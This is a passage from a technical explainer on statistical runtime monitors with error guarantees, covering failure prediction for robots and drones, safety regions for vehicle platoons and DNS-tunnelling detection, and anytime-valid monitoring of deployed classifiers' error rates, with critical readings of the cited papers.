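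The guarantee also holds only if the real aircraft's parameters are one more draw from the range used in the simulations. Engineers fly these tests because they are unsure of those parameters, and if the real values lie outside that range, the bound no longer applies.

### Learning from a person who stops the robot

The neighbour score comes from earlier work on human feedback by Feldman and a partly different group of colleagues. A person watches a robot's runs, usually in simulation, and stops a run as soon as it looks unsafe. The last state of a stopped run becomes an unsafe example. Nobody has to write down a rule for what counts as dangerous, which helps when, for example, people differ in how fast they will let a drone fly near them. The monitor misses at most a share ε of the runs that the person would have stopped, so the bound is relative to that person's judgement.

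Since stops may be few, the method uses each one both as a neighbour and for calibration. It leaves each stop out of its own comparison, because a stop's zero distance to itself would otherwise spoil the guarantee. With 25 stops, each has 24 possible unsafe neighbours, while a new state has 25. The extra neighbour can only make the new state appear closer to the unsafe examples, so any resulting error is towards warning.

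The calibration concerns only the last state of each run, but the monitor checks every state. The extra checks can add warnings but not remove them, so the miss rate for the whole run is no higher than the miss rate at its last state. However, an early warning counts as a success under this bound even if it was accidental, and a warning can come as late as the moment when the person would have stopped the run. The flight-test monitor gets its 0.25 seconds by taking its examples from before the failure.

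In one simulation, a small drone flew towards a goal among four obstacles that its controller had no information about, and it crashed in 52% of flights. Feldman and colleagues calibrated a monitor on 25 crashes with ε = 0.2. In 50 further flights with the monitor there were no collisions, though it warned often. The guarantee alone would have allowed about five collisions without a warning (50 × 0.52 × 0.2). Over 20 repetitions, the neighbour score separated safe from unsafe flights better than a support vector machine and a neural network, and about as well as the best random forest. Using both safe and unsafe neighbours gave fewer false alarms than using either kind alone.

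In a second simulation, a drone steered through a gate using camera images. One author watched 200 flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. With calibration on 30 of these stops, the average miss rate again stayed within the bound. The choice of image representation affected only the false alarms, and a simple compression of the images produced fewer of them than a large pre-trained image model.

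The calibration data must include every common kind of failure. When the calibration crashes came from only one side of the room, the miss rate rose well above its 5% target as flights on the other side became more frequent. When a quarter of the data came from the other side, the miss rate stayed near 5% regardless of how later flights were split between the two sides. If a fifth of future crashes are of a kind missing from the data, the miss rate can rise by at most 20 percentage points.

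Acting on the warnings can change the kinds of failure that occur. Feldman and colleagues first tried preventing the controller from entering the region that the monitor had learned to flag. The drone still crashed in 32% of flights, mostly at the corners of obstacles, which the learned region did not cover. A second design intervened only after a warning, steering the drone towards a previously safe path, and reduced crashes to 14% of flights. Up to the warning, these flights had the same distribution as the calibration flights, so the monitor remained calibrated.

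### Calibrating the worst moment of a successful run

Failures take more runs to collect as robots improve. If a robot fails in 5% of its runs, 20 failures take about 400 runs, while 20 successes take about 21. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) add in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that provoking failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that failures come in too many kinds to collect them all. They study robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations, and their monitor, FIPER, needs only successful runs.

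Checking a run many times doesn't weaken a bound on misses, but it makes false alarms harder to bound, because the false alarm rate per step doesn't determine the rate per run. Suppose a threshold gives a false alarm at 1% of the steps in successful runs, and each run has 50 steps. If the steps were independent, about 39% of successful runs would contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Real steps depend on one another, so the figure could be anywhere from 1%, if the same few runs contain all the alarms, to 50%, if no run contains more than one.

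The remedy is to take the largest score from each successful calibration run and rank these scores from lowest to highest. In these monitors, a high score means danger. With 50 successful runs and a permitted false alarm rate of 10%, the threshold is the 46th score in this ranking. A new successful run triggers a false alarm only if its largest score exceeds the threshold, which happens with probability 5/51, or 9.8%, by the usual ranking argument.

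Scores often rise and fall during a normal run, for instance when the robot grasps an object, so a constant threshold high enough for the busiest phase will miss trouble in a quiet one. A band that varies over time avoids this problem and still uses one number per run. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, build theirs as follows.

1. Divide the successful calibration runs into two groups, and extend shorter runs to a common length by repeating their last score.
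2. From the first group, compute the average score μₜ at each step t and a typical spread σₜ around it.
3. For each run in the second group, find the largest value of (sₜ − μₜ)/σₜ over the whole run, where sₜ is the run's score at step t.
4. Choose a level h that only the permitted share of these largest values exceeds, and set the threshold at step t to μₜ + hσₜ.

Suppose h is 1.5. At the start of the task, the average score is 0.20 and the spread is 0.05, so the threshold is 0.275. During the grasp, the average is 0.40 and the spread is 0.10, so the threshold is 0.55. A score of 0.50 would then trigger an alarm at the start but not during the grasp.

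The fourth step has to count the new run among the ranked values, as conformal prediction does. With ten runs in the second group and a permitted rate of 10%, an ordinary 90% quantile would be the ninth value, which a new successful run exceeds with probability 2/11, or 18%, so the correct choice is the tenth value. With hundreds of runs, the difference is small. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, use the uncorrected quantile for their own monitor and say that its false alarm level is therefore only approximate. The band formulas in Römer and colleagues and Park and colleagues also lack the correction, but both papers present the bound without saying that it is approximate.

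Even a correct band doesn't limit how often the monitor misses a failure. Rolland and colleagues point out that a robot that picks up the wrong object may move exactly as it would in a successful run. A monitor that looks for unusual movement can miss such a failure however carefully its designers set the threshold, so they have to measure the miss rate by experiment.

### Three thresholds for one monitor

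FIPER combines two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the robot's camera images and other readings are. A neural network learns to reproduce the output of a second, fixed network on successful runs, and its error tends to be larger when the input is unlike anything in those runs. The second score measures uncertainty about what to do next. The robot's controller generates many possible movements for the same scene, and the score is their entropy, which is high when the movements are scattered and low when they fall into a few tight groups. If half the movements pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, in two tight groups, the entropy is low even though the average distance between movements is large.

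The monitor adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and warns only if both sums exceed their thresholds. Requiring both can only remove alarms, so a bound on false alarms for either score also holds for the combination, but some of the removed alarms may be correct.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks. Three were simulated and involved sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object. In the other two, real robots folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair under a table. The researchers compared the constant threshold and the band with a third option, which sets the threshold separately at each step and has no guarantee per run. The table shows averages over the five tasks. The last column gives the time of the alarm as a share of the maximum run length, for only the failures the monitor caught.

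| Threshold | False alarm bound per run | Failures caught | False alarms | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from each run's largest score | Yes | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Band, from each run's largest deviation | Yes | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Set separately at each step | No | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The main results use the third threshold, because it did best on a measure that rewards both accuracy and early warning. The often-quoted detection rate of 91% therefore comes from a version of FIPER that has no false alarm guarantee and interrupts about a third of successful runs. The versions with a guarantee missed 28% and 41% of failures. FIPER was still more accurate than four earlier methods. The average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone was 78% for FIPER, compared with 69% for the best of the four.

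False alarms also exceeded the permitted rates under the two guaranteed thresholds. The permitted rates ranged from 1% to 10% and averaged 5.5%, but the measured rates averaged 13% and 16%. One likely reason is that most test runs took place under altered conditions, such as blocks of a new size, which the bound doesn't cover. Another is that Römer and colleagues used the same successful runs to train the unfamiliarity score and to set its threshold. The network will tend to give lower scores to runs it has trained on than to new successful runs, which makes the threshold too low.

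The two real-robot tasks had only ten successful runs each. A constant threshold based on the largest score from each of ten runs can't have a false alarm bound below 1/11, or 9.1%, so it could attain only the 10% rate out of the ten permitted rates in the experiment. The band uses some of the ten runs to compute the average and needs at least nine in its second group to attain the same rate.

### Failures for training, successes for the threshold

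Hide-and-Seek, a method by Park and colleagues, uses failed runs to train its score but only successful ones to set its threshold. It monitors the internal activations of vision-language-action models, which turn images and language instructions into robot movements. The training data record whether each run failed but not when. An earlier method, SAFE, labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including the many steps when the robot was still doing well.

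Hide-and-Seek replaces these labels with two comparisons. First, it trains the highest score in a failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin. Second, it takes the sharpest rise in the score within a failed run as the probable start of the failure, and trains the average score after that point to be higher than the average before it. In the tests, this estimate was compared with the start that GPT-5.2, a language model, marked from the recorded videos. The two differed on average by no more than 2% of the run's length. Four human raters agreed with GPT-5.2's markings in about 91% of their ratings.

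Hide-and-Seek scored between 71% and 89% in simulation and between 91% and 97% on a real robot arm. The score is the average of two shares: failures caught and successful runs that raised no alarm. For the failures it caught on one simulated benchmark, the alarm came on average 2% to 8% of the run's length before the marked start of the failure. One version of SAFE warned up to 27% of the run's length after the marked start. A warning close to the start of a failure gives an operator a chance to intervene, though it may still be too late to catch a falling object.

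The miss rate cannot be read from such averages. A score of 83% could mean that the monitor catches 86% of failures and raises no alarm on 80% of successes, or that it catches 76% and raises no alarm on 90%. The permitted false alarm rates in these tests were also high, at 15%, 20% and 25%. For tasks not used in training, the threshold was set from successful runs of other tasks, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability then holds only approximately.

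They could have bounded misses instead. One of the models succeeded about half the time, so its 210 training runs should have contained roughly 100 failures. Setting aside about 20 of those and calibrating on the highest score in each would have supported a marginal 5% bound on misses for the familiar tasks, though perhaps with many more false alarms. A team that has already collected failures can choose which error to bound based on its priorities.

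### Thresholds that move after deployment

All these monitors keep the threshold they had at deployment, even as the lighting changes, grippers wear and engineers update the robot's controller. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that keeps learning from the outcome of each run. It refits only the last layer of its network, which combines the internal features into a score, and separately adjusts the alarm threshold.

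The two adjustments solve different problems. If failing runs no longer score higher than successful ones, no threshold can separate them. The researchers replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms in which the task or the controller changed without notice. After the change, a fixed monitor gave a failing run a higher peak score than a successful run of the same task 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. An updated monitor did so 66% of the time, but it needed outcomes to learn from and was no better than the fixed one in the first ten runs after a change. Before any change, it did slightly worse.

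The threshold τ changes only after a successful run:

τ ← τ + η(A − α),

where A is 1 if the run had an alarm and 0 if it had none, α is the target false alarm rate and η is the step size. With α = 0.10 and η = 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. The threshold stops drifting when one successful run in ten has an alarm.

Leaving out failed runs is essential, because an alarm in a failed run is correct and shouldn't raise the threshold. When Jadhav and colleagues updated the threshold after every run in one set of simulated tasks, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29% of failures. When they updated it only after successful runs, the false alarm rate was 8.2% and the monitor caught 94% of failures. Updating after every run misses so many failures because it aims for alarms in 10% of *all* runs. If a third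 of runs fail, catching 30% of the failures already produces that many alarms.

The 94% includes alarms that came too late to help. In these simulations every failing run continued until its time limit, so an alarm based only on elapsed time would have caught all the failures in the same tasks, with a false alarm rate of 10%. A stricter test counts only alarms raised before the end of the task's shortest successful run. On another set of tasks, the updated monitor caught 48% of failures by that point, while the fixed one caught 39%, and the updated monitor gave fewer early false alarms.

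The update rule has a guarantee that doesn't require exchangeability. After N successful runs, the false alarm rate over all of them differs from α by at most (1 + η)/(ηN), which is 21/N for these settings. The difference is at most 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 successes but could be as much as 21 points after 100, so the bound is loose at first. It also doesn't cover misses.

Because the bound covers the whole history, it permits long periods with many more false alarms. Across the simulated test suites, the overall false alarm rate was 8.2% to 8.9%, close to the 10% target. Under compound drift, when the lighting and the colour of the objects changed together, it was 19% to 37%. The robot also failed most often under compound drift, in 45% to 78% of runs. At a failure rate of 77%, a block of 60 runs contains only about 14 successes, probably too few for the threshold to adjust.

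In these experiments the alarms never interrupted a run, so the researchers always learned whether it succeeded. In practice, an operator who stops the robot after an alarm will often not find out. If the rule skipped those runs, it would count only the successes without an alarm. Each would lower the threshold, and false alarms would become steadily more frequent. To prevent this, the operator would have to let some runs continue after an alarm, which is reasonable for a robot sorting blocks but not for a pilot approaching a structural limit.

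## Vehicle platoons and network attacks: marking the inputs where error stays below the level

In a vehicle platoon, several vehicles drive close together and coordinate their speed by radio. If the leader brakes, the risk of a collision behind it depends largely on conditions the platoon can measure beforehand, such as speed and spacing. Designers can therefore mark the safe combinations in advance and have the platoon warn whenever it leaves them. *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2023) shows how to define a safe region like this with almost any binary classifier. Members of the same group have since applied the idea to network attacks and robot navigation.

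### A boundary that moves with one number

The method starts with a trained classifier that labels each input x safe or unsafe, and makes it *scalable* by adding a parameter ρ that moves its boundary. The scalable classifier computes f(x, ρ) and labels x safe if the result is below 0. For every x, f must increase continuously with ρ and go from negative to positive, so raising ρ shrinks the region labelled safe. Any classifier with a numerical output f̂(x) can be made scalable by setting f(x, ρ) = f̂(x) + ρ.

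For each input x, exactly one value of ρ, written ρ̄(x), puts x on the boundary. An input with a high ρ̄(x) stays in the safe region even when the boundary is strict, so ρ̄(x) works as a surrogate safety score. The designers then set the boundary in four steps.

1. Choose the permitted error ε and a small probability δ that the calibration set is unlucky.
2. Collect n independent labelled cases from the conditions in which the monitor will work, with n at least (7.47/ε) ln(1/δ).
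3. Compute ρ̄(x) for the unsafe cases only, and sort the values from the highest down.
4. Set the alarm threshold ρ_ε to the r-th value, where r is εn/2 rounded up. The safety region S_ε contains every input with ρ̄(x) above ρ_ε. If there are fewer than r unsafe cases, S_ε contains all possible inputs.

With ε = 0.05 and δ of one in a million, n is about 2,064 and r is 52. The region then contains 51 unsafe calibration cases, or 2.5% of all 2,064. The gap between 2.5% and 5% allows for an unlucky calibration set.

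Designers can also try several versions of the classifier and keep the one whose region contains the most safe calibration cases. Trying m versions on the same calibration set raises the permitted probability of failure from δ to mδ, which is a small increase when δ is one in a million.

### The probability that the theorem bounds

For all but a share δ of calibration sets, Carlevaro and colleagues prove that

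Pr[x is unsafe and x ∈ S_ε] ≤ ε.

This guarantee holds with high probability, so it is stronger in that respect than the driver alert's marginal guarantee. But it bounds a joint probability, the share of *all* cases that are both unsafe and inside the region. The paper describes this quantity as the probability of danger given that the input lies in the region, which can be much larger.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 situations a platoon meets would end in a collision. The monitor accepts 200 of the 1,000 without a warning, and 50 of those 200 would end in a collision. The joint probability of acceptance and collision is 50/1,000, or 5%, so the monitor satisfies the theorem with ε = 0.05. Yet a quarter of the situations it accepts are unsafe, and it misses half of all unsafe situations. In general, the error among accepted inputs is the joint probability divided by the share of inputs accepted,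 and the miss rate is the joint probability divided by the share of inputs that are unsafe.

When danger is rare, the monitor may satisfy the bound without ever warning. If 2% of situations end in a collision, a calibration set of 2,064 cases will contain about 41 collisions. That is fewer than 52, so the region covers every input. The theorem still holds, because only 2% of cases are unsafe and accepted, but the miss rate is 100%.

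### Braking platoons

Carlevaro and colleagues tested the method on 20,000 simulated platoons of four to nine vehicles, driving at 10 to 90 km/h with initial gaps of 4 to 9 metres. In each simulation the leader braked, and a gap that shrank to a minimum such as 2 metres counted as a collision. The inputs also included the vehicles' weights, the quality of the radio link and the leader's braking force. In a real platoon the braking force would not be known in advance, so the system would have to use an assumed value, such as the hardest braking expected.

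The researchers built regions from three types of classifier, each with nine settings, at ε = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. The usefulness of a region depended heavily on the classifier. At ε = 0.01, with 10,320 calibration cases, regions based on logistic regression contained about 5,370 safe cases, while those based on support vector machines contained between 825 and 2,361. A platoon using the smallest region would receive warnings in most safe conditions.

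The published error rates don't fit the theorem well. The calibration sets have the sizes the formula gives for a δ of one in a million, so the joint probability on test data should be about half of ε and should almost never exceed it. But 28 of the 81 published values exceed ε, and one is 0.16 at ε = 0.10. With about 16,000 test cases at that level, chance can't explain a gap that large.

One possible explanation is that the table gives the share of collisions among accepted cases instead of the joint probability. At ε = 0.10, a region with 51 collisions and 495 safe calibration cases would have an error of 9.3% among accepted cases, which rounds to the published value of 0.09. The published values also tend to be higher for regions with fewer safe cases, as expected under this explanation. If so, the theorem may have held in every test, but the regions often failed to meet the limit a platoon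 operator would care about.

### Inputs with only one plausible label

The group's 2024 paper connects these regions to conformal prediction. For each input, a conformal classifier gives a set of plausible labels, which can contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither. Carlevaro and colleagues give the label "safe" a score of −ρ̄(x) and "unsafe" a score of ρ̄(x), so a high score means a poor fit. They score the true label of every calibration case and use the usual ranking rule to choose a cutoff s_ε. The set for a new input contains each label whose score is at most s_ε.

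For example, if s_ε is 2, an input with ρ̄(x) = 3 gets only "safe", one with ρ̄(x) = −3 gets only "unsafe", and one with ρ̄(x) = 1 gets both. With a very accurate classifier, s_ε can be negative, and inputs near the boundary then get no label.

The *conformal safety region* contains the inputs whose only plausible label is "safe". The *conformal safety set* contains the inputs with ρ̄(x) above |s_ε| and always lies within that region. If an unsafe case falls in either one, its label set omits the true label. This happens in at most a share ε of all cases on average, so the probability that a case is both unsafe and in the region is also at most ε, which is the marginal version of the bound.

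The researchers applied the method to DNS tunnelling, in which an attacker hides other traffic inside the lookups that translate internet names into addresses. Each of their 10,000 examples describes traffic using 12 statistics about the size of queries and answers and the time between them. For all three types of classifier, the label sets omitted the true label in at most a fraction ε of cases, and the joint error in the region also stayed below ε.

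In this application, however, the target label is "tunnel", not "safe". The region contains the traffic that the system confidently identifies as an attack, and the bound limits how much harmless traffic falls inside it, so it limits false alarms, not missed attacks. *CONFIDERAI*, the paper on if-then rules, uses the more neutral name *conformal critical set* for the inputs whose only plausible label is the target. Carlevaro and colleagues note there that the target can be "no collision" when safety comes first, or "failure" when the designers want to avoid false alarms.

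### Definite answers that are nearly always wrong

The classifiers in *CONFIDERAI* use rules such as "if the mean query size is between two given values, the traffic is an attack". In the September 2023 preprint, the score for a label is a sum with one term for each rule that predicts the label and applies to the input. A term is large if the input lies close to the edge of the rule or if the rule performed poorly in training.

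Carlevaro and colleagues tested the score on ten datasets, counting an error whenever the label set omitted the true label. Two of the datasets concern tunnels that carry remote logins (SSH) or peer-to-peer traffic (P2P). At ε = 0.05, both had an average error of 5.3%, close to the permitted level, but their label sets were very different. The last row of the table follows from the others because a set with both labels can't be an error and an empty set always is, so the remaining errors must come from sets with one label.

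| Share of test cases at ε = 0.05 | SSH | P2P |
|---|---|---|
| True label missing from the set | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Set with no label | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| Set with one label | 5.6% | 89.3% |
| Set with both labels | 94.4% | 5.4% |
| Errors among sets with one label | about 95% | about 0% |

On the P2P data, the classifier gave a definite answer in most cases and was almost always right. On the SSH data, it rarely gave a definite answer, and about 19 of every 20 definite answers were wrong. Average coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the true label, was 94.7% on both datasets, so the difference does not show up in that average. By the same calculation, about half or more of the definite answers were wrong on eight of the ten datasets.

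The 2023 score may be partly responsible. Taken literally, its definition scores a label as an empty sum when the input satisfies none of that label's rules. An empty sum is zero, the best possible score, so the label always stays in the set even though no rule supports it. If the input satisfies rules only for its true label, a definite answer can appear only when the true label drops out, and that answer is wrong. The results on MQTTset, a collection of traffic from connected household devices, fit this pattern, because the share of definite answers equals the share of errors at all four values of ε.

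In the June 2024 version of *CONFIDERAI*, Carlevaro and colleagues multiply the score's terms instead of adding them and include a factor for overlapping rules. An empty product is 1, the worst possible score, and each additional rule in favour of a label improves that label's score. This change should remove the problem, so the figures in the table apply only to the 2023 score. The same five researchers published *A novel score function for conformal prediction in rule-based binary classification* (Narteni, Carlevaro and colleagues, 2026) in *Pattern Recognition*.

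The 2023 preprint also reports that predictions of SSH tunnels were correct about 94% of the time inside a region fitted around the critical set. But it defines this figure by counting the points in the region that belong to the critical set, so the figure seems to measure how closely the region matches the label sets, not how often the predicted attacks are real.

Both datasets satisfy the conformal guarantee, apart from a small excess that chance could explain. But the guarantee barely limits the error rate among definite answers when they are rare. If a classifier gives a definite answer in 5.6% of cases, an average error of 5% over all cases allows up to 89% of those answers to be wrong (0.05/0.056).

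### The error among accepted inputs

A platoon that receives no warning will keep driving, so a runtime check needs to bound the probability of danger given that the monitor accepted the situation.

Toscano-Duran, Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues state their guarantee in this form in *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions* (2025), but they cite the 2023 paper for support, and it proves only the joint bound. They simulated 10,000 runs in which 20 small robots crossed paths, and classified the runs by how evenly the robots were spread over the space. The table shows three error rates for their two methods of setting the boundary at ε = 0.10. The first two columns are calculated from the published rates, which imply that about 60% of runs had no collision.

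| Method | Unsafe and accepted, among all runs | Unsafe, among accepted runs | Accepted, among unsafe runs (miss rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of unsafe cases (2023) | 4.8% | 9.6% | 11.9% |
| Conformal prediction (2024) | 6.8% | 11.8% | 16.9% |

Both methods kept the joint probability well below 10%, as the theorems require. The conformal method's error rate among accepted runs exceeded 10%, so it did not meet the guarantee as the paper states it. Toscano-Duran and colleagues prefer this method because it classified more runs correctly overall, but a safety monitor should prioritize errors among accepted runs. The regions also can't yet provide a warning in time, because their inputs are statistics of the complete run. The researchers leave choosing safe settings before a run to future work.

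Designers can bound the error among accepted inputs directly. They first fix the region, then collect new independent cases that fall inside it and count the unsafe ones. The binomial calculation for the driver alert applies here too. If none of 59 accepted cases is unsafe, designers can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of accepted inputs are unsafe. Collecting 59 cases takes longer if the region accepts few inputs, but a simulator can make this easier. The limit should also be well below the share of all inputs that are unsafe, since otherwise a monitor that accepts everything could pass.

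This bound holds only while unsafe situations remain about as common as they were in the test. Suppose a region accepts 90% of safe situations and 10% of unsafe ones. If a tenth of all situations are unsafe, the error among accepted inputs is 1.2%. If half are unsafe, perhaps because the road is icy, the error rises to 10%, even though the miss rate has not changed.

Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2025), in *Exact characterization of ε-Safe Decision Regions for exponential family distributions*, work out how the boundary should move in response. They define a stricter region, containing only inputs x for which the probability of danger given x itself is at most ε. This also keeps the error among accepted inputs below ε. If p is the share of situations that are safe, the region contains the inputs that satisfy

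ln[f(x | unsafe) / f(x | safe)] ≤ ln[p/(1 − p)] + ln[ε/(1 − ε)],

where f(x | unsafe) and f(x | safe) are the probability densities of x in unsafe and safe situations. With ε = 0.05 and p = 0.9, the monitor can accept an input that is about 2.1 times as likely in safe situations as in unsafe ones. With p = 0.5, the input must be 19 times as likely.

Designers rarely know these densities, so Carlevaro and colleagues approximate the region with a support vector machine trained for many values of p, then adjust its boundary to the current value. In a simulated example with a 5% limit, the approximations wrongly accepted at most 0.9% of unsafe cases. But the data came from two normal distributions, and the adjustment has no exact guarantee. They also offer the 2023 region as a substitute, but that brings back the joint bound. For now, a platoon operator who needs a guarantee would have to test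 accepted cases separately for each kind of road condition and have the platoon warn in any untested condition.

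## Image classifiers with known labels: testing whether average error has passed a limit

An error rate measured before deployment may no longer hold once conditions change. If the true labels become known after the predictions, a monitor can keep measuring the error during use and warn when it has risen too far. In a 2021 paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022, Podkopaev and Ramdas showed how to do this while limiting the chance that the monitor ever gives a false alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* calls their method supervised risk monitoring. It is the most direct way to compare a classifier's average error with a preset level.

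### The alarm line

Let R₀ be the model's risk before deployment and Rᵢ its expected loss on the i-th prediction afterwards. The running risk after t predictions is

R̄ₜ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ) / t.

The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the monitor tests two hypotheses against each other:

- H₀: R̄ₜ ≤ R₀ + ε at every time t.
- H₁: R̄ₜ > R₀ + ε at one time t or more.

A harmful shift makes H₁ true. The monitor can't observe either risk, so it works with bounds. Before deployment, it computes an upper bound U on R₀ from labelled calibration examples, and this bound is too low with probability at most δ_S. During use, it recomputes a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk whenever new labels arrive. The probability that Lₜ is *ever* too high is at most δ_T. The monitor warns as soon as

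Lₜ > U + ε.

If there is no harmful shift and both bounds are correct, then Lₜ ≤ R̄ₜ ≤ R₀ + ε ≤ U + ε at every t, so the monitor never warns. The probability that at least one bound fails is at most δ_S + δ_T. If the designer chooses these to add up to δ, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. This guarantee holds however the data drift during deployment, provided that the examples are independent and the loss is bounded.

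For example, suppose a classifier misclassifies 10% of its calibration set, the upper bound U is 12.5%, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The alarm line is 17.5%. If the error observed since deployment is 20% but the lower bound is only 17%, the monitor gives no warning. It warns once further labels raise the lower bound above 17.5%.

The margin of 2.5 points between 10% and 12.5% is about what Podkopaev and Ramdas obtained from 1,000 labelled examples in a simulation. The cruder Hoeffding's inequality would give 4.3 points for δ_S = 2.5%. Even with the 2.5-point margin, the monitor will probably never report some harmful levels of error. If R₀ is 10%, for example, a running risk of 16% exceeds the tolerance, but a correct lower bound on that risk can't exceed 17.5%, so the monitor will most likely not raise an alarm however long the problem lasts. Halving the margin takes roughly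 four times as many calibration examples.

A fixed limit is simpler than a tolerance. To learn when accuracy has dropped below 80%, the user sets the monitor to warn once Lₜ exceeds 20%. This needs no upper bound on the earlier risk, so all of δ can be used for Lₜ, and the alarm line equals the limit. A fixed limit suits a requirement such as "wrong at most 10% of the time". If the model's normal error is acceptable but known only approximately, a tolerance is more suitable.

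### Checking after every prediction

An ordinary confidence bound can't be used as Lₜ because it is valid for only one check at a sample size fixed in advance. The usual lower bound subtracts a multiple of s/√t from the average loss, where s is the standard deviation of the losses. At the 10% level, this bound is too high in about one check in ten. If an engineer checks after 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 predictions, each check relies almost entirely on new data, so the chance of at least one wrong bound is about 27% (1 − 0.9³). Checks in between raise that chance, and an engineer who keeps checking forever is certain to get a wrong bound.

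Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the problem with series of up to 1,000 random values, each equal to 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. They allowed the bound to be wrong in at most 10% of series. The ordinary bound exceeded the true mean of 0.6 about as rarely as it should when they computed it once for each series, but when they recomputed it as the data arrived, the share of series in which it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%. An anytime-valid bound stayed within 10% in both cases.

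Designers of robot monitors solve a similar problem by ranking the highest score from each complete run. A deployed classifier has only one run, with no set end, so it has no complete runs to rank.

An engineer could also divide the permitted error among the checks, allowing δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second, and so on. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this with a check after every 25 values and found that the margin stopped shrinking. Calculation shows that it settles between 11 and 12 percentage points, so the bound on a true mean of 60% stays near 49% however much data arrives. This happens because the permitted error falls so fast that the stricter requirement cancels the benefit of the extra data. Shares proportional to 1/i² for the i-th check fall more slowly and let the margin shrink, but in the simulation this bound was still looser than the anytime-valid one. Dividing the error treats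 each check as a separate chance to go wrong, although successive checks share most of their data.

### Betting against a candidate risk

One way to build an anytime-valid bound is to bet against each possible value of the risk. For a candidate value m, the monitor follows these steps.

1. Start with an imaginary wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next loss Z, choose a stake λ between 0 and 1/m, using only past losses.
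3. After seeing the loss, multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(Z − m).
4. Rule out m if the wealth ever reaches 1/δ_T.

The lower bound Lₜ is the smallest value of m that the monitor has not yet ruled out.

With m = 17.5% and λ = 1, an error multiplies the wealth by 1.825 and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.825. If the true risk is 17.5%, the average factor is 0.175 × 1.825 + 0.825 × 0.825 = 1, so the bet is fair. The wealth shrinks on average if the true risk is lower and grows on average only if it is higher.

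Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, limits how often luck alone can produce a large wealth. Suppose the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the bettor stops on reaching 1/δ. The expected final wealth is then at most 1. If the bettor reaches 1/δ with probability p, the expected wealth is also at least p/δ, because wealth is never negative, so p ≤ δ. With δ_T = 2.5%, the monitor has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 40 when betting against the true risk, however often anyone checks.

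This proof assumes that the risk stays the same, or at least never exceeds m. The running risk can stay below m even if the risk exceeds m in some weeks. A bettor who stakes more in those weeks than in the others could then become rich although the average is within the limit. For drifting data, Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore use another anytime-valid bound, the conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bound, which applies to the average itself. It subtracts a margin that depends on V, the sum of the squared differences between each loss and the average of the losses before it. When the losses vary little, V is small and the bound is tight.

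### Digits, fog and changing class proportions

The original experiments tested whether the monitor could distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In one simulation, the data came from two overlapping classes, and class 1 made up 25% of cases before deployment. The classifier was optimal for that mixture. The published settings imply that it misclassifies about 6% of class 0 and 33% of class 1. Its overall error therefore starts at 12.7% and rises as class 1 becomes more common. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the change counts as harmful once class 1 makes up about 44% of cases.

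Podkopaev and Ramdas tested 20 class mixes, with class 1 making up between 10% and 90% of cases. Each test used up to 2,000 new labelled examples and was repeated 250 times. The monitor needed fewer examples when the shift did more damage, and bounds that adapt to the variation in the losses detected harmful shifts sooner than Hoeffding's inequality. In a further test, class 1 grew from 25% to 85% of cases, rising 10 percentage points every 200 examples. The monitor consistently detected the rise in running risk when it used the bound for drifting data.

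The image tests used MNIST-C, a collection of handwritten digits with artificial corruptions. A small neural network trained on clean digits received images with motion blur, with a zigzag line across them, or with the digit moved to one side. The tolerance was 10%. Only moving the digit was consistently harmful, and five separately trained networks gave the same result. This is good evidence for monitoring the loss itself, because moving the digit looks like the mildest of the three changes, and a person judging by appearance would probably have worried about the others instead.

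On CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted photographs of ten kinds of object, the network gave a set of possible labels for each image. Podkopaev and Ramdas calibrated these sets to omit the true label at most 10% of the time, with 95% confidence, and added fog at three strengths. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the heaviest fog was consistently harmful. Lowering the 10% limit to 5% made the sets larger and the fog less harmful, though the heaviest fog still caused warnings. This kind of monitor can therefore fail to warn when predictions become less useful, because a larger set still counts as correct if it includes the true label.

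These experiments show that the method works on small, artificial problems. In the tests on corrupted images, the corruption was also present from the first monitored batch, which is the easiest case for a monitor that averages over all batches since monitoring began.

### A long good record delays the warning

Suppose the classifier in the earlier example makes 10,000 predictions with an error of 10%, and then a camera fault raises the error to 40%. The alarm line is 17.5%. After k further predictions, the running risk is

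(10,000 × 0.10 + k × 0.40) / (10,000 + k),

which reaches 17.5% only at k ≈ 3,333. By then the classifier has made about 1,333 errors since the fault began, 1,000 more than it would have made at its old rate. This calculation leaves out the statistical margin. If the lower bound lies one percentage point below the running risk, the monitor needs about 620 predictions more.

The delay is proportional to the number of predictions made before the fault starts. The same fault takes about 333 predictions to push the average error past the limit if it starts after 1,000 predictions, and about 33,333 if it starts after 100,000. A classifier that has worked well for years could fail for months before its lifetime average passes the limit.

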